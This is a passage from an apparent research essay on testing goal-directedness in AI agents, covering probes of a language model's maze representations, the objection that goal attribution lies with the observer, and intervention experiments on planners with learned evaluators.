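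Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This conclusion is open to doubt. A map unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make some wrong moves look right, since one or two of the four directions usually lead towards any target. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstruction did. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal reversed this result, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

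Another probe tested whether the model's activity contained plans for its upcoming moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activity before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent from activity afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases, but guessing would succeed in 0.1 percent. The activity after reasoning gave better predictions of the first four moves but worse predictions of longer sequences, so reasoning seems to have focused the model on what to do next.

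Editing the language model's activity mostly failed to change what the model did. Edits worked only when the researchers made them in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, edits based on the probes often redirected the agent. Arghal and colleagues therefore showed that the information is present in the language model, but not that the model uses it in the form they found.

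### The objection that no such test is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a position paper by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that all these methods measure how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system.

Part of the argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it from another mouse. Each description fits the behaviour, and an observer can always add another detail.

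Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an observer can't tell whether a system is goal-directed just by looking inside it, because different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow.

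MEG also assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing, and the other has to reason about what the first expects. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that using a formal measure requires researchers to specify which objectives they are considering, which makes their interpretation explicit and lets other people check it. The score is relative to those objectives, but anyone who uses the same objectives and data will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard take a similar view, and don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only in suitable settings.

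That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but interventions allow a stronger one.

If two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can create that situation. Putting yellow plastic in one corner and white cheese in another would show which the mouse runs to. Some ambiguity always remains, since nobody can test every description, but the remaining descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation tried. The failed classifiers are weaker evidence than they look because they used raw weights, which are hard to interpret when many different settings produce the same behaviour. The successful Sokoban probes used a network's activity instead.

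### Changing one part of a planner at a time

The abstract of *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* calls for interventions that distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one. A planner with a learned evaluator suits such interventions because engineers can change one part without changing the others.

They should first stop all learning and keep an unchanged copy of the agent for comparison. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend identical copies for experiments on machines in general, with repeated runs of each, because even two identical copies can act differently by chance. If the agent pursues what its evaluator favours, the changes should have these effects:

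| What the engineers change | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's scores | Head for a different outcome at once, with its knowledge of the world intact |
| The world and the world model together | Reach the same outcome by a different route |
| The world model alone | Simulate reaching the same outcome, but possibly end up somewhere else |
| The planning horizon | Usually pursue the same outcome, but cope with longer or shorter detours |

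**The evaluator.** Suppose engineers replace the corridor agent's value function with one that counts only the left exit. From cell 0, the agent now goes left. From cells 7 to 9, it still goes right, because it can simulate reaching the right exit and predicts a reward of 10. To make it go left from those cells too, the engineers also have to change the predicted rewards.

As a control, the engineers can double every predicted reward and value. A planner that takes the highest-scoring plan should behave exactly as before. With MPPI, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, so they should also double the temperature to keep the planner's behavior unchanged.

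If a real change to the scores has no effect, the policy that proposes plans may be controlling the behaviour. An observer could help test this by replacing the policy's proposals with random ones and repeating the test, provided the search is large enough to find good plans without the policy. The drawer robot under gentle search would probably respond only weakly to a new evaluator, because it stayed close to its imitating policy.

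To test whether the agent plans with its world model, engineers can reverse the controls, so that the command for "left" moves the agent right, and make the same change in the world model. The agent should still reach the correct exit, without retraining, by using the opposite commands. A policy that had only learned which command to give would walk the wrong way.

If the engineers reverse the controls only in the world model, the agent at cell 0 simulates a walk to cell 3 but steps into the left exit. Somebody who watched only its movements might conclude that it now preferred that exit. Its rollouts would show that its preference had not changed, so the engineers need to record both where the agent predicts it will go and where it goes.

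They should edit the predictions directly if they can, because retraining the world model can also change what the evaluator's scores refer to.

**The planning horizon.** With exact scores, the corridor agent goes right from cell 0 whether it simulates one step, three or six, so an unchanged destination is poor evidence about whether it searches. Blocking the route is more informative. If the way round the wall takes five steps, the three-step planner may stay at cell 5, as before. A five-step planner can simulate the whole detour and takes it, because the detour scores 4.30 and waiting scores 3.87.

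An observer can test how much the agent's pursuit of the goal depends on the evaluator's values by setting them all to zero while keeping the predicted rewards. The three-step agent then goes left from cell 0, and it reaches the right exit only if its horizon is extended to ten steps or more. In a larger task, the planner should also sample more plans as the horizon grows, because long plans are harder to find.

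Sometimes a longer horizon will change the agent's destination even though the evaluator is still working. Either the evaluator misjudged a state where the shorter plans ended, or the longer plan relies on an error in the world model or in the scores of later states. Engineers can carry out the new plan somewhere safe and compare the result with the rollout. If the agent ends up somewhere other than where the rollout did, the world model was wrong. Otherwise, they should check the scores, starting with those of the two states where the old and new plans end.
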